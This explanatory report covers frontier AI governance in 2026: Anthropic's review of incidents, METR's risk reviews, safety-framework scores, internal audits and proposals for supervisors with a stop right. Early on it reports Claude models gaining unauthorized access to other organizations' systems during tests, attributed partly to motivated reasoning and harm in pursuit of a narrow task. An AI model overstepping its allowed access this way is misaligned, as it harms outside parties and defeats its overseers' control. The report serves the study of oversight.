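After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behavior. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

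Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

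All four happened in tests the same outside partner had built. The partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the open internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and failed to connect them, whereas at Anthropic nobody had flagged the evidence, which was in stored transcripts. A right to escalate concerns doesn't help if no one has noticed a problem. The fourth incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. The people who approved that report apparently could not have known about the incident, because the company discovered it only six months later.

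Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, the company attributed them to the faulty setup rather than to misaligned goals. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to a failure of operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

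The description affects who has to act. The security team could fix the problem if it lay only in the setup, but if the models were also at fault, the people who train them and decide on their release needed to know. A separate incident supports the view that the models were also at fault. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. However, all these models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic gives released versions, so the incidents are only weak evidence of how customers' copies would behave.

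### METR's reviews of the Risk Report

In August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or a severe hidden misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if they did.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the report's conclusion was right, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version,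 they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for a low risk estimate matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe unnoticed, a 10% chance that it is misaligned enough to try, and a 20% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.2%. A later model that is certainly capable would raise the risk to 2%, and if its safeguards also failed half the time, the risk would be 5%. An executive who remembers only that METR agreed the risk was low could approve that later model for a reason that no longer applies.

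Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, so this power seems to have had little effect on the published review.

METR had much more access for its second review, in November, which covered the risk that AI could speed up its own development. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July.

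Such thresholds leave much to judgment. Anthropic counts its main threshold for automated AI research as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. On 8 July, it clarified that the overall pace must increase. If progress would have slowed to 40% of its usual pace without AI's help, and that help keeps it at the usual pace, then AI is making research two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic argues that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. The distinction is reasonable, but it requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe, and the people who make that estimate have an interest in the answer.

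### The delays announced in November 2026

On 24 November, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, a dispute at Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models. In *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*, Farrell (2026) writes that employees had clashed with executives over models far more powerful than any the public had used. Some wanted training to stop completely, while others thought the models could be kept under control. Farrell's summary does not separate the views of Anthropic's staff from those of OpenAI's.

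Six days later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model. A passage from the essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), shows that the six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, though some headlines described it as a delay to a release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes two further steps.

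| What Anthropic limited | Reason | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model, moved from November to January | Security of the weights and quality of alignment | At least six weeks, or longer if progress is unsatisfactory |
| General release of new frontier models | Classifiers against misuse were not good enough | Better classifiers |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Testing was unfinished | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |

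The delay to pretraining is the most unusual of the three because it postpones the creation of a more capable model. A hold on public release still leaves the model available inside the company, where a launch review might not cover it.

Staff pressure may not have caused the delays. Pretraining had been due to begin in November, and Amodei wrote that the company had decided "recently", so the decision may have come before the Axios report. Amodei also said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay to pretraining. Employees may have argued for it internally, in which case escalation worked, but the public accounts do not identify anyone who did.

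Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, rose by about 7% after the announcement. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little or valued the caution, but a single day's movement can have other causes. The demand on staff is easier to see. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

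In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Dario Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but argued that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Six weeks might be enough to improve the security of a model's weights, but it is very unlikely to be enough to learn how to control an AI much smarter than people, which is Lifland's main concern.

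The delay also bears on the dispute over the February revision. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause partly because slowing down alone might leave it behind, yet it later did so anyway. Supporters of the revision can reply that the company was still careful under flexible rules. Critics can answer that if Anthropic could accept a six-week delay, it could also have kept a binding promise to make short delays.

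Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing claims about control by asking for a named decision-maker, a date, a measurable number and a stop that someone has used or tested. Anthropic's announcement supplies most of this, since the company halted real work for a stated minimum period. But Amodei wrote only that "we" decided, so it is unclear whether the officer proposed the delay, the board discussed it or anyone objected.

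### Standards that depend on a few people

Only someone senior could have made the November decisions. A pretraining team would probably not have postponed its own project, and no single team could have moved more than 100 people out of other departments. Two people with the final say can also apply one standard to every model and, if they hold strong views about safety, insist on it when teams are eager to launch.

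The same arrangement offers little protection if the chief executive or the officer leaves or has a change of view. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. A voluntary standard lasts only if leaders uphold it every time someone might prefer to drop it. If leaders had a 95% chance of upholding it each time, it would last through 20 decisions only about 36% of the time. Putting the standard in writing makes dropping it more visible, but a company can still withdraw a written commitment, as Anthropic did with its old promise to pause.

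The pressure on those leaders may be growing. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, and some people questioned whether that culture could survive a stock market listing. A company spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center. They could both be right if the founders' aims are unchanged but newer employees care less about safety. In that case, leaders who rely on staff to notice problems would receive fewer warnings.

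Johnson says that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. They could tell the board or the trust if a Risk Report omitted something important. That would give the two decision-makers less control over what others know, but it would not give the evaluators the right to stop a release.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help train later ones. Amodei has suggested that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Even a short wait could help if evaluators test the model during that time and the company extends the wait when they find a problem.

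The next decision is whether to begin pretraining in January. Anthropic has said it could wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress, but the same leaders would judge whether they have done enough. They could rely less on their own judgment by publishing the required security and alignment standard beforehand and asking the trust to confirm that the company has met it.

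## Rules and proposals on who must decide

Anthropic's policy names the two people who decide on its models. Few other developers' policies do this. Researchers who grade these policies want more companies to assign responsibility clearly, and some lawmakers now require companies to describe how they govern such decisions. But when responsibility is assigned, the person named may become a scapegoat for a decision that others made, and a sign-off that should reflect careful thought may become a formality.

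### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

The nonprofit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 25% if it had partly addressed a criterion with few details, and 75% if it had covered it thoroughly with minor gaps. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed every score.

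Microsoft scored 75% on risk ownership, Anthropic and NVIDIA scored 50%, and the other nine companies scored 25% or less. Only Abu Dhabi-based G42 had a dedicated management committee for AI risk, and the median score for having such a committee was 0%. But ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their go/no-go protocols.

Most companies had therefore described how they decide on a release without making clear who is responsible for the risk. If a released model later caused harm, the heads of research and safety could each say the other had been responsible, even if everyone had followed the protocol.

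The scores measure written promises, not behavior. A company may run careful internal reviews but publish little about them, or it may break a promise that earned it a good score. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. G42's high score warrants extra caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

A company that copied the best governance provision from each of the others would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%. SaferAI's researchers suggest that suitable practices already exist but companies have not adopted them. Companies may also prefer vague promises because breaking a specific one is more obvious to the public.

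### Who accepts the remaining risk

Several companies have replaced their frameworks since SaferAI graded them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from June. The table uses the current rules for Google DeepMind and Meta, but relies on SaferAI's findings on the previous rules for Microsoft and xAI.

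| Company | Who accepts residual risk | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No named person or body | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Before February 2026 |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer, or possibly the Director of Alignment and Risk | April 2026 |
| xAI | Unclear, with few details on risk owners | August 2025 |

Google's February 2025 framework named three internal councils, but the next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", a phrase Google still uses. The current version adds a section on governance, which Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The framework does not identify this forum, and outsiders still don't know which of its members would answer for a bad decision.

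Meta gives inconsistent accounts of who can approve a release. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve it, while another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Under the first account, the director, who also runs the risk assessments, could accept the results of their own work and approve a release alone.

Meta is also developing a channel for employees to report breaches of the framework, including anonymously. All reports will go to these two people and an internal governance team. A complaint that the director approved a release too hastily would therefore reach the director too, whereas Anthropic's staff can take a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member.

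Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The index also covers areas such as technical research, so it is only indirect evidence of how either company makes decisions.

### Three lines of defense

Meta says it manages risk through "Lines of Defense", an approach that is common in banking. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, explains how an AI developer could use it. The first line is the people who build the product and manage its risks. The second is a group of specialists who help them and challenge their work. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the whole arrangement works and reports to the board rather than to management.

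Suppose a company with this structure has to decide what to do about the model that failed one new test a week before release. The research lead has to work out what the result means and propose a response. One executive, such as the chief scientific officer, has ultimate responsibility for the risk. Schuett advises against dividing that responsibility among several executives, to avoid diluting it.

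A risk team under a chief risk officer asks how the research lead knows that the result is noise, and lawyers check whether the release would break any rules. If the chief risk officer disagrees with the plan, they can tell the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The internal auditors do not decide on this release, but they might check how many of the last 20 results that teams dismissed as noise turned out to be real, and tell the board whether the company handles such results well.

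This arrangement leaves the decision with the people who build the model and their managers. The risk team can challenge them but cannot stop them unless the company gives it that power, so it would be weaker than the independent technical authority that investigators proposed for NASA.

Schuett argues that companies should generally avoid giving the risk team's job to technical safety researchers, who rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Excluding them could be harmful at an AI developer, where they may be the only people able to question a test result. One of the main criticisms of the three lines of defense model is that the second line, the risk team, often lacks the expertise to challenge the first. Critics also argue that the risk team stays too close to the people earning the profits and sees only what they choose to show it.

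Most large companies use the model anyway. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with it said their organization followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The best evidence covers only internal audit, and some of it is weak. One study surveyed the heads of audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited units perceived a larger drop in risk than managers of other units, but these perceptions could be wrong.

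It would be hard to call the executive who owns the risk a scapegoat, because that person also controls the work. The chief risk officer is more exposed, because after an accident the public may blame the executive with "risk" in their title, even if that executive objected and had no power to stop the release. A written record of the objection would help protect them. The risk team's reviews are the most likely to become mere paperwork. This happens if the team only collects forms from researchers and signs off without making its own judgment.

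### Internal audit and its limits

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that part-time directors need someone inside the company who does not work for the executives the board oversees. The chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how reliable that estimate is. Schuett cites OpenAI's former board, whose members reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld information, but he does not claim that auditors would have prevented the crisis.

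Auditors could check whether a developer runs the tests it needs, and whether the people interpreting the results also want to launch the model. They could sit in on those discussions and question convenient interpretations. Worried employees could also talk to the auditors, who would be outside management but able to handle secret information.

An internal audit of OpenAI's monitoring in the spring, before the Hugging Face attack, might have found that the monitoring did not cover the cybersecurity tests. An audit would have done little for the on-call staff on 27 June, also before the attack, because they needed a quick decision about a test that was already running.

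Schuett acknowledges three limits of audits. First, they cause friction and delay, perhaps weeks or months if auditors find a serious flaw and the board investigates. Second, their benefits depend on the auditors' skill, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Third, executives may informally influence auditors who formally report to the board. Schuett describes staying independent as a constant challenge for every audit team.

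A board can become falsely confident if executives have captured its auditors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's testing has a serious flaw, and the directors believe their auditors would report such a flaw 80% of the time. If the auditors never raise a false alarm, a clean report should lower the directors' estimate to about 2%. But if executives have persuaded the auditors to report only 20% of serious flaws, the true chance after a clean report is about 8%.

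Schuett recommends using outside auditors as well. A company could also give only the board the power to dismiss the head of audit or set their pay. This would reduce executives' influence over auditors, though auditors would still need executives' cooperation to get information.

Audits can reduce paperwork or add to it, depending on how auditors work. If auditors look only at documents, teams will learn to produce good documents. Schuett wants auditors to attend meetings and interview staff, partly to find out whether teams comply with the safety framework only superficially. Audits can also make scapegoating less likely, because auditors examine how the company reached its decisions before anyone is looking for someone to blame.

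### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed rules on internal responsibility. Companies that sign it agree to assign four jobs: overseeing how the company manages systemic risk, owning that risk, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving independent assurance that the process works. A company can meet this standard by assigning oversight to a board committee, ownership to the executives who run research or products, support and monitoring to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, and assurance to someone such as the head of internal audit.

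This is close to the three lines of defense model. The important rule is that the executive who monitors the risk should not also run research or product development. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive responsible for both research and safety, which would fit this rule poorly unless another executive monitors the risk.

California's *SB 53* leaves the choice of decision-maker to the company. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it reviews risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company, and which governance practices ensure that it carries out these steps. The law also requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees who work on safety risks. The company must share their reports with its officers and directors every quarter, so a warning can reach the board even if the employee's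 manager dismisses it.

The law mentions internal use separately, which matters because it defines "deploy" narrowly. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the term covers making a model available to a third party, but not when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Tests like those that led to the Hugging Face attack would not count as deployment.

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though SaferAI's researchers write that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines may unintentionally encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise of approval by an "appropriate" body than a promise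 of approval by its chief safety officer.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so public embarrassment may matter more than the fine.

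Illinois goes further and requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits starting in 2028. Auditors could compare what a company says about its decisions with what its staff did, which regulators in the other states may struggle to do from published documents. But the audits assess compliance with the rules a company has to follow, so if those rules don't name a decision-maker, auditors may have little to check.

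The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire auditors before anyone has settled what the audits should check. A company could formally meet the commitments with a safety team that has no say in releases, unless the standards specify what the team may do.

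### A named owner for each decision

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose naming an owner for every consequential decision and recording the decision before the company acts on it. The record would include who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Staff would later add the outcome. The public would see a summary with the owner's name, but only an independent supervisor would see objectors' names, so that junior employees could object safely.

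This would answer many of the questions that OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face incident leave open. But people can record a decision only if they recognize that they are making one. The staff who advised on 27 June that the test did not need to stop may have thought they were just answering a routine alert.

Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate the objection that a named owner could become a scapegoat. They want the owner to be senior and any later review to judge whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence, even if it turned out badly. These protections are sensible, but an executive could still name a deputy as the owner and make clear which decision they wanted. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, people who delegated an unfair choice escaped most of the punishment. A named owner who could not have refused without losing their job is probably a scapegoat. The record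 should also show who appointed the owner and whether anyone more senior expressed a preference.

The number of decisions makes it harder to keep sign-off from becoming paperwork. Suppose a model involves 300 consequential decisions and one executive owns them all. Spending an hour on each would take seven and a half working weeks. Five minutes on each would take only 25 hours, but the executive would mostly be signing what others had written. A company could instead divide ownership among many people and reserve senior owners for decisions that are irreversible or that somebody has challenged.

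Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that staff may also write down an objection only after the decision, so that the record shows dissent that could not have affected it. Automatic time stamps would make this easier to detect.

They would apply the same idea to AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. An agent that nobody renewed would stop, so this rule is less vulnerable to neglect than a sign-off, where a forgotten form lets the agent continue. The rule would fail if owners set their agents to renew automatically.

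### A supervisor with a stop right

Developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that access is not enough. They want each company to have an independent team that can halt three actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment. All participating developers would pay into a common fund for these teams, so that no company directly paid its own supervisor. The person with the power to halt these actions would not report to the chief executive.

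Most disagreements would not reach that stage. The supervisor would first raise a concern with a named senior person, then with the board and finally with an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. Without time limits, a company could discuss the concern until after the launch.

The proposal borrows from bank supervision, which also shows how the right to order a stop can fail. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore record and review the supervisor's decisions not to act, as well as its decisions to order a stop.

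If a release goes wrong, the company can also make the supervisor a scapegoat for not stopping it. Staff might take less care because the supervisor can stop a release, and a supervisor who expects to be blamed may halt too many safe ones. The company's own decision-maker should therefore remain responsible for approving each release, even when the supervisor doesn't object. A quick right of appeal, which Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose, would limit the harm from mistaken stops.

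The power would never be used if the company set the triggers so high that no model reached them. It would also rest at first on a contract, and a developer facing an expensive halt might withdraw just when the power was needed most. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting supervision needs a law. They suggest that, until there is one, the stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to sign does not fall behind the rest.

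### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that each developer publish two figures for every new generation of models. The first is the time to build, from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time to check, which is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents it decided in advance. Together, the figures can show whether a company is accumulating "review debt" by building new models before it has resolved important questions about earlier ones. They do not measure safety, because a review's length does not determine its quality.

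Suppose that a company builds a new model every four months without pausing, and that one team does all the checking and needs five months for each model. The review of the first model finishes five months after that model is ready, when the company has already started building the third. The delay grows by a month with each model, so the review of the fourth finishes eight months after that model is ready.

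To prevent this, the company would announce in advance which parts of the review it must complete before it takes the next step. This is stricter than the fixed 14-day waiting period that Anthropic is trying, which can end before the evaluators have finished. But a fixed period is easier to verify, since nobody has to judge whether a review is complete.

Once the figures are public, executives and investors may unfairly blame reviewers for holding up the next model, and the easiest way to improve the figures is to examine less. A company could also shorten its list of required checks until every review finishes on time, which would make the rule a formality. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the supervisor keep both clocks and an independent body define a completed review. Until the supervisor and the independent body exist, the developer would keep its own time and publish its definitions,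 so outsiders could at least see when it changes them.
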